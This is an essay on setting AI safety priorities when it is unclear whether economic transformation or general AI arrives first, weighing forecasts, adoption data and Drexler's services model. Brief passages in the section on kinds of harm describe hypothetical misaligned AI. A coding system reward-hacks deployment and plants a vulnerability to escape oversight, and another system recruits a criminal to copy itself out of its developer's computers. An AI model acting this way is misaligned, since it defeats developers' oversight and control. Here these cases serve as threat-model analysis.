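# Setting AI safety priorities when it is unclear whether economic transformation or general AI comes first

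## The two orders in which AI could change the world

AI could transform the economy and the state before or after anyone builds a general AI system. Transformation would come first if many specialized tools spread through laboratories, offices, armies and ministries until the economy and the state no longer worked as they used to. General AI would come first if a developer built one system that could do almost anything a skilled person can do at a desk, while the rest of the world had changed little. Anyone with money, staff or political attention to devote to AI safety has to allocate it before knowing which will happen first, and some of their options are much more useful in one case than in the other.

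### Effects and abilities

Much of the confusion comes from two terms that sound alike but measure different things. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for a funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet that definition without thinking like a person or having most human abilities, as long as it was good enough at something important enough.

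Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in three ways. The first is to be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition. The second is to be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that does so. The third is to be able to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Because this third criterion tests ability, a system that meets it counts as transformative on the day its developers finish it, even if nobody ever uses it. Anyone asking which comes first therefore has to use the rough definition and count only effects that actually happen.

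*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) splits the loose term "transformative AI" into three levels by the extent of the change. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources of the time. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level meets Karnofsky's threshold. A fair amount of the disagreement about order is probably disagreement about how large the change must be. Someone who counts a change on the scale of electricity may well expect it before general AI, while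 someone who requires one on the scale of the industrial revolution may not.

A *general agent*, by contrast, is defined by ability. It is a single AI system that can plan and carry out nearly any cognitive task a skilled person can. The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but one compilation has over 20 definitions of AGI and related terms, and some of them include economic effects. OpenAI's 2018 definition was systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, object that this describes the state of the world rather than the machine, since whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what firms and governments let it do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses an ability test instead, planning for a system that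 at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### Four combinations

Since one term is about effects and the other about abilities, the world can have neither, either or both.

If neither economic transformation nor general AI arrives, AI stays a good assistant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. Its "slow" scenario gives a fair picture of this world. In 2030, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, tops up an online grocery cart and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Economists expect labour productivity in that scenario to be growing by 2.0% a year in 2050, against 1.94% in 2025, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

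Transformation without general agents might look like one of Karnofsky's examples, in which AI systems read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments. Technological progress speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, though none of the systems could manage a restaurant. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow for a broader version, close to Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services, in which many separate systems together do most jobs. Transformation might require even less automation than that. In the "extreme" scenario of an economic model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year.

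Narayanan and Kapoor describe how general agents could arrive without transforming the economy. In their account, a company announces a system that beats people at nearly everything anyone can test. Hospitals, courts and factories then spend decades finding products that work, retraining staff, reorganising and waiting for the law to change. Some limits remain however able the system is. For example, society will not let it run large medical experiments on people by itself, so it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job. Economists seem to find this sort of world plausible. In the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, yet the median economist forecasts GDP growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with labour force participation falling to 55%. Those are big shifts, but the United States has seen both levels before.

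Shah and colleagues have in mind a world with both general AI and economic transformation when they describe runaway growth. AI systems automate research, which produces more and better AI systems, and eventually machines build and run the factories, using far more energy than the world uses now.

AI could transform the economy before general AI arrives (*transformation-first*) or after it (*general-agent-first*). But one or both of these changes may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think it is uncertain whether general AI would transform the economy even in the long run.

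### Kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues group the dangers largely by who, if anyone, intends harm, because that affects which defences work. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the adversary is the AI system itself, which pursues something its developer did not intend. Their example is a coding system whose developers reward it whenever its code goes live. It learns to get code deployed, which is not quite the same as writing good code. Once it has more permissions and less supervision, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight.

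*Mistakes* involve no adversary, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, which play little part in arguments about the two orders. *Structural risks* arise from incentives and interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented the harm. One example is humans gradually losing control as they hand political and economic responsibilities to AI systems, perhaps with a sensible reason each time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

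*Power concentration* means that a small group gains control over a state, an economy or the world that others can no longer check. This scheme has no separate category for it. Shah and colleagues mention it under misuse, because a person who can automate enough actions no longer needs other people's cooperation, and they put entrenched dictatorship under structural risk. But they define misuse as use against the developer's intent, which excludes a chief executive who uses the company's own AI against everybody else. A plainer definition of misuse, as harm an AI system causes because a person directs it to, includes the chief executive and is better for questions about power.

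### The common view of which risks dominate

People usually associate each order with different risks. If transformation comes first, many people have powerful tools, but none of the tools has long-range plans of its own. The main risks are then misuse, structural harm and power concentration, which come from the people who use the tools and the incentives they face. If general agents come first, the main worry is misalignment, because a system could then pursue a hidden goal over a long period. But they also argue that the world adopts new technology slowly, so researchers would get extra time to work on misalignment before much depends on these systems.

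In Shah and colleagues' account, AI makes misuse worse by giving its users weapons expertise and something like a large workforce, while law, policing and social norms take time to adapt. None of this requires a general agent. But the form of misalignment that worries them most does need an unusually capable system, one that can hold a long-term goal, know that people do not share it, and plan around them. They regard misalignment without long-term goals, such as a loan-scoring system's bias against a minority, as easier to identify and address.

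Misuse remains a concern even if general agents come first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned general agents pose catastrophic risks and that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the misuse risk. This is not very surprising, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for bad users as well.

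The promise of extra time looks less reliable, because it depends on the danger coming through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. A general agent that its developer uses only in-house, for AI research, could be dangerous without having diffused at all.

### Forethought's three paths

*The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest recent case that the order should change priorities. Its central argument is that early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, so whoever faces the later, larger problems will do so in a different world. The essay illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

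On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. The world suddenly has to deal with superintelligent agents, possibly rogue ones. On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth across many sectors. People learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human level. Some people become billionaires, and many lose their jobs. Research speeds up but still needs humans, and the intelligence explosion comes later. On the *epistemics first* path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working as infrastructure in the background of platforms they already use.

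Forethought identifies different priorities for each path and lists them most fully in the newsletter edition of the essay, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*

| Path | The world when general agents arrive | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with similar institutions | Prepare to automate safety research; perhaps prepare a coordinated slowdown; leave other transformations to a world that has superintelligent help |
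| Turbocharged economy | AI is a much bigger political issue, governments may lag behind industry, and different groups may hold power | Learn to use huge amounts of automated cognitive labour well; take plans that need strong political will more seriously; plan for governments that cannot keep up, or that somebody captures; build legal and technical frameworks for human-level agents |
| Epistemics first | People with the right AI systems understand the strategic situation far better than anyone can today | Lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination; rely less on today's decision-making processes; study how AI assistants could mislead people, and measure which tools deserve trust |

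The turbocharged economy, which raises worries about captured governments and the balance of power, fits the common view fairly well. The silent intelligence explosion does not, because general agents come first on that path and safety researchers get *less* time. General agents also come first in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, but adoption takes decades and the implications are nearly opposite. So even if we know that general agents will come first, we also need to know how long their effects will take to arrive.

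Real events would also be less orderly than these paths. The turbocharged economy scenario has AI agents of roughly human level well before its intelligence explosion, so it might be hard to say strictly which order it belongs to. Forethought concedes that different transformations would often build up in parallel, and treats them as separate thresholds for convenience.

Forethought thinks the case for concentrating on the silent path is weak, though it does not call doing so a mistake. Part of its reasoning is about leverage, or how much good an effort does if a given scenario happens. It also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture.

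### Order is not the same as date

Forethought also thinks that understanding the early transformations would guide action at least as much as understanding AI timelines, the forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose two foundation directors both expect general agents in 2032. One expects that by then AI will have automated a large share of office work, brought down one or two governments and become the main election issue. The other expects 2032 to look like 2026 with better software. They should probably fund different things, even though they agree on the date.

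Experts seem to differ in much this way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarizes a survey by Karger and colleagues, economists put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, AI experts 62% and highly accurate forecasters 55%. But Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Individual economists were also unsure. Their 80% intervals for GDP growth in 2050, given rapid progress, ran from 1.0% to 7.0%. GDP is only a proxy for transformation, since a surveillance state, for example, could change the world without adding much to GDP.

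More evidence about what AI systems can do may not resolve this disagreement. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether general AI would transform society at all is mainly a philosophical one about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself. If they are right, two people who disagree about the order could watch the same system pass the same tests and still disagree.

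The sooner general agents arrive, the less time other tools have to spread, so the date is some evidence about the order. Forethought treats this as one of the strongest arguments for the silent path. It replies that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so the systems that precede general agents should already be able to change a great deal, and that adoption can be quick once a product is good enough. Some three years after ChatGPT's launch, about a billion people were using chatbots every week. That is still far from an industrial revolution, though, and both foundation directors could cite the figure to support their own view.

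## How to tell which order is under way

Telling the two orders apart requires four separate measurements: how broad one system's abilities are, how long it can work without help, how far firms and governments have adopted it, and whether output, jobs or institutions have changed. The first two show how close a general agent is, and the last shows how close transformation is. Adoption connects them because a system has no effect unless it is used, although many widely used products change very little. For example, a billion weekly chatbot users is consistent with either order, because the figure shows little beyond the popularity of chatbots.

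In transformation-first, most firms use AI and productivity is growing at several times its usual rate, although no single system can do much outside its own speciality. In general-agent-first, one system can do most desk work for days at a time, but few organisations rely on it and the economic statistics look ordinary. A broad system that needs correcting every few minutes is still an assistant, so any transformation would have to come through the people using it. If all four measurements rise together, the world is on something like Forethought's turbocharged path, and it may not be worth arguing about which came first.

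All four readings will probably be partial for years, so how fast each one changes matters more than its current level. It helps to write down thresholds in advance. For example, we could say that a general agent has arrived when one system can complete nine in ten of the projects that remote freelancers do, and that transformation has arrived when productivity has grown at three times its normal rate for a few years. These numbers are arbitrary, but without any thresholds it is easy to decide afterwards that we expected whatever happened. Each reading also needs a date, because statistical offices publish more slowly than AI developers.

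### What one system can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced what is probably the most useful single test of breadth. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of results at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's newest model scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same model scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, 64.9% on a simulated robotics test and, with tools, 74.2% on a set of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, which is a wide range of work for one system.

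The 41.3% comes from one model at a high-effort setting. The other three models' scores in Anthropic's comparison range from 17.9% to 21.3%, so in late 2026 the best model can do about two-fifths of these projects and the others about one-fifth. A freelance project also has a written brief and a clear end, whereas much of an ordinary job is finding out what needs doing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more general version of this complaint, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that revealed very little about whether it could practise law. The objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index than to an exam, because clients paid for the work in the Index. But the Index still doesn't test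 working with colleagues, handling office politics or taking responsibility for what happens after the work is delivered.

It is harder to measure how long a system can work unaided, partly because machine hours and human hours are different units. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent given a single prompt produced almost all of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Mathematicians had not solved these problems in any amount of time, so there is no human time to compare with the three hours.

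The evaluation group METR collects other examples in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). In one, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked a model to look for software vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning. METR adds that human expertise can contribute in ways that are easy to miss, through how people choose the problem, train the model and check the answer. Companies also have little reason to report overnight runs that found nothing. In both examples the system could check whether it had succeeded, which is not true of tasks like running a sales department for a week.

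### The argument for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of decades of delay on a four-stage process. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. They think each stage has its own speed limit and that most of the delay comes after invention, so their argument is meant to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

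Products take time to develop because practising in the real world is slow and expensive. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, which produces better driving. This took them over two decades because they could not speed up the loop by crashing huge numbers of cars. Much of what organisations know is also in people's heads, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

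AI adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Adoption can be slow even when mistakes do little harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

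Reorganisation is the slowest stage. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise American productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Some institutions never reorganise. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

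Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there will be a single moment when AI automates most of the economy. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing.

### The argument for fast diffusion

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. It came out the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and people have treated the two as rivals since. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the diffusion argument.

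The AI Futures Project's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors use ChatGPT on their own. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A general system is also easy to fit into existing work, because people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague.

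They do not accept that hours of use measure importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. They also question the self-driving example, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The two decades that self-driving has taken may reflect how much data past AI systems needed, and future systems may need less.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important adopters are AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers face few of the usual obstacles to using their own systems, including for AI research. The project also expects superintelligent systems to help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

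Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment, which can put a product in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, is different from diffusion, which takes longer because people must learn to use the product well. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the count included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the AI Futures Project's 76%, which shows how much an adoption statistic depends on the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop that drives an intelligence explosion.

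Much of this dispute is about different adopters, and each side may be right about its own. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about hospitals, courts and ordinary firms. The AI Futures Project is more convincing about anyone who can act without an organisation's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. It therefore makes sense to measure adoption separately for the average firm and for whoever can move fastest.

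### Adoption in late 2026

The best official series on business use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which raised measured adoption to about 18%.

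On the broader question, the share of all US businesses using AI rose about seven percentage points in eleven months, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Census data. If that pace held, half of US businesses would be using AI by around the end of 2029. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this is a rough guide to the current pace and a weak forecast. The Bureau has since reworded the question again, which will make the next comparison harder.

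AI adoption is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. He was updating a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show adoption falling among large companies. A year later, adoption was rising steadily among firms of every size, so a few months of decline in this series may mean very little.

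All these figures don't distinguish between a firm that uses AI once a fortnight and one that has rebuilt itself around AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether their firms used AI and how intensively. They found that 69% of the firms actively used AI, far more than in the Census data, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week.

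Less evidence is available for governments. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI "daily or several times a week", and $800 million of American defence contracts with four AI developers. Neither figure measures how many decisions now depend on AI, because frequent users could be tidying up emails and a contract shows only what the military plans to do.

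### Jobs and output

In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when about half as many firms used AI. Tabarrok notes that they were also similar across firm sizes, so the overall result is not obscuring a large effect at big firms just because most businesses are small.

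Yotzov and colleagues similarly found that nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their own firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years. Even if they are right, AI would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is welcome but far short of an industrial revolution.

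The most striking evidence on the other side is an estimate that Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and a group called RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall comes from firms not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

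If that is right, layoff counts miss most of the effect. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) relays an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had created roughly a million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. This second-hand estimate deserves little weight, and it could be accurate without accounting for people whom firms never hired.

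AI probably explains some of the missing jobs, but nobody yet knows how many. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The timing also makes AI less likely to be the main cause, at least early on. Five months after April 2023, fewer than 4% of businesses were using AI to produce anything. The stronger evidence that AI played a part is the share of job postings that are entry-level. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI heavily, while it barely moved across the broader economy. However, those industries may also have hired the most beginners in 2021.

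Some of the gap between AI's ability and its economic effect exists only because the measurements were published at different times. The Census employment answers and the executives' survey are from early 2026 or before, while the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is from November. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay cites average GDP growth and unemployment below 5% as support for slow diffusion, but we would also expect both shortly before a fast change.

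### Fields that have already changed

AI may have already changed nearly everything in a few fields without this showing in economy-wide averages. Mathematics is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of its 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, according to Leech and colleagues. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs, and 42% come with a complete computer-checked proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including this one.

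This seems to meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test for narrowly transformative AI, a practically irreversible change in one domain, because a theorem can't be unproved. But the profession has changed less than its output. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), one mathematician, Tim Santens, wrote that the discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation", which suggests that most of the institutional change is still to come.

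Effects outside mathematics are even smaller. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, though he argues that progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in the rest of science and technology.

Counts of solved problems can also overstate or understate AI progress. OpenAI's model fully solved roughly 6% of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted, which is impressive but leaves many failures. Tao (2026) warns that mathematicians could run short of good problems. Anyone can invent endless open questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but few have informative answers. The rate of important solutions might therefore fall in 2027 simply because AI has used up the best questions.

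The discovery of software vulnerabilities is the other strong case. METR found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited has grown far more slowly.

METR's third category, making programs faster or more efficient, suggests that AI does not transform every field in which a computer can easily check the answer. Such improvements are among the easiest work to check, but as of August METR saw no clear acceleration in them. Stockfish, a chess program, was improving at its usual pace, and its developers credited a language model with only one change. METR calls this a puzzle. Developers might be keeping their best discoveries private, or people might have spent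 more on running AI to find vulnerabilities. Either way, mathematics is a poor guide to which field will change next.

The evidence mostly supports the claim that general ability is ahead of economy-wide change, while a few fields have already changed. "General" slightly overstates the ability of a system that falls short on most freelance projects. In the fields that have changed, output has changed more than institutions.

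### A forecast for 2029

In November 2025 the two rival camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI systems unable to discover new science independently. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before then. The three *AI 2027* forecasters had recently moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

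If mathematics counts as science, the prediction about discovery failed within eight months. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics", including on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. More results followed in October.

The better defence of the forecast is that the forecasters had laboratory science in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor have always argued that other sciences progress only as fast as experiments on the world allow, and a proof needs no experiments, patients or ethics approval. On that reading, the forecast is still unresolved. A weaker defence is that the models did not work "independently", since people trained them and chose the problems. But we credit doctoral students with their proofs even when a supervisor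 chose the problem.

The rest of the statement has held up better. People still do most jobs. The camps also expected AI to do very well on tests while remaining unreliable at everyday errands, and an 89.3% score at operating a computer still falls short of the reliability people want when booking travel. The camps' clearest mistake was a shared prediction about AI's abilities, which is a reason not to treat agreement between opposing camps as strong evidence about what AI will be unable to do.

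Evidence from late 2026 suggests that general AI will come first. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 percentage points in thirteen months, while business adoption rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months, and measured effects on output are close to zero. The comparison is crude because the two percentages measure different things. Economic transformation could still come first if firms quickly adopt systems that can already do two-fifths of freelance projects, before anyone builds one that can do the rest.

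| Measurement | Reading | How it can mislead | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of one system | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026 (Anthropic); the best was 2.5% in October 2025 (Mazeika and colleagues) | One model is far ahead of the rest; projects come with clear briefs | No general agent yet, but rapid progress towards one |
| Unaided work | About three hours of computing per mathematical result (Leech and colleagues); a working exploit overnight (METR) | Machine hours are not human hours; failures often go unreported | Long unaided work where success is easy to check; unclear elsewhere |
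| Adoption by firms | 24.6% of US businesses in autumn 2026 (Kent Applied); 40.7% of those with 250 or more staff (Willison) | Any use counts; the Census Bureau keeps changing the question | Steady growth, slower than the growth in ability |
| Adoption by governments | 51% of surveyed government employees used AI at least several times a week in 2025 (AI Futures Project) | Frequent use may be trivial | Wide use, unknown dependence |
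| Productivity | Nine in ten executives saw no effect over three years, as of early 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | Older than the newest models | No economy-wide transformation |
| Jobs | 1.5 million missing US white-collar jobs (Irwin and Brown); 95.7% of firms report no effect (Tabarrok) | Interest rates and pandemic hiring; firms may not notice the hires they never made | A possible early effect of uncertain size |
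| Particular fields | Dozens of open mathematical problems solved within a few months (djbinder); sharp rise in vulnerabilities found (METR) | Good problems may run out; few practical effects so far | Narrow transformation has begun |

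## Whether to push for narrow services before general agents

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that general agents will come before economic transformation, but the order isn't fixed. Developers choose what to build, firms choose what to buy, and funders and governments can favour one kind of system over another. Forethought suspects that the order may be "pretty malleable", so a planner could try to change it as well as prepare for it. Trying to change the order is worthwhile only if narrow services are safer than general agents and outside pressure can affect which comes first.

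### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest argument for services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he complained that people who worried about AI assumed advanced AI would resemble an idealized model of a human decision maker. He instead expected a growing collection of separate services, which he called *comprehensive AI services*.

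A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. Drexler's example is translation, where the system takes in one text and produces another, which completes the task. Extensive knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics might improve its translations, and it could have more of this knowledge than any person does. But if its developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate, because any other use of computing is wasteful.

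Drexler then applied the same idea to AI research. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate those of AI researchers too. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better neural network designs, although people still had to decide what the software searched through. Drexler thought that using better tools to make the next ones was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. No system has to rewrite itself, because stable tools build other stable tools, and developers can test each one before release.

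A collection of narrow services could eventually do whatever a general agent could, because one of them develops new services. If no existing service can do a task, the collection can produce one that can. Someone might still build a general agent later, but by then it would add little.

Drexler gave several reasons why misaligned agents would be less dangerous in such a world. A system whose job ends with the current text gains nothing from long-range plans. Developers can restrict what each component knows and which resources it can use, even if nobody understands how it works inside. Services can check one another, and Drexler considered collusion between them fragile. Defenders would also have superhuman security services before facing a superhuman agent.

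He thought services could still empower bad actors, produce addictive applications and help someone build a dangerous agent. But he considered the problem of what AI systems might choose to do fairly tractable, and thought his work drew attention to how people might choose to use them. This is close to the common view of the transformation-first scenario.

The services model is partly a forecast that narrow services will come before general agents, and partly advice to push for that order. We could follow the advice without believing the forecast, but that will be harder if the market is moving toward general agents.

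### Would the services stay separate?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people at most difficult cognitive jobs well before anyone built a superhuman agent. He was sceptical of much of the rest of the proposal, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

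Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. An AI system might well have separate internal parts, but Ngo expected systems that learn their own divisions to outperform systems whose divisions people have to specify or understand. People also use the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

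Drexler's report argues that a general agent only seems simpler, because calling it one system neither explains nor simplifies the abilities it would need. That may be true, but developments since 2019 mostly favour Ngo's view. The model that performs best on freelance projects also operates computers and answers academic questions, and its developer did not build a separate system for each task.

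Ngo had also suggested that services could come first if deep learning kept succeeding wherever training data was plentiful, without learning to reason in general. A system could then imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law. After the mathematical results of 2026, this no longer seems to describe the technology well.

Drexler's service model still describes many products that companies sell. A customer may buy a coding assistant or a claims processor, but these products often run on a general model and may add little more than instructions and permissions. Their safety then depends on how well those instructions and permissions restrict the model.

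### How tools become agents

Even if services stayed separate, their users might gradually hand over control to them. In Ngo's example, an AI system advises a chief executive, and other AI systems carry out the decisions. Once the executive can no longer improve on the advice, the company has no reason to keep paying an executive. The narrow systems then merge into a larger one with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other ways AI could go wrong.

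The essayist Gwern Branwen had made a more general argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to carry out that advice, so buyers will prefer a system that acts on its own. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which experiments to run or what data to collect will learn faster. If so, both buyers and developers have reasons to turn tools into agents, even if they would rather not.

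Drexler's main reply is that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. If a company takes three weeks to decide whether to enter the Brazilian market, it loses almost nothing by having a person spend an afternoon checking the plan. This is fairly convincing for rare, slow decisions, but it doesn't help with high-speed trading or defence against cyberattacks, where waiting for a person may defeat the purpose. The check might also become a formality if the person approves every plan because the plans are always better than their own.

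A separate problem with Drexler's hope that defenders get good services first is that the dangerous services could arrive first, even in a world with no general agents. Many services that would reduce risk, such as judging how disruptive a technology will be or finding the blind spots in a government's plan, seem to need broad reasoning, while many that would increase risk only need to solve technical problems. Software security is a partial example, since AI became very good at finding vulnerabilities before anyone had a trustworthy AI adviser on what to do about them. But defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, so a single service can both raise and lower risk.

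Ngo also doubted, less confidently, that technical researchers should concentrate on services even if services come first. He pointed out that reducing a risk from 50% to 45% does more good than reducing one from 5% to 0.5%. If unified agents will eventually exist anyway and are much more dangerous than services, research on agents is probably the better use of time.

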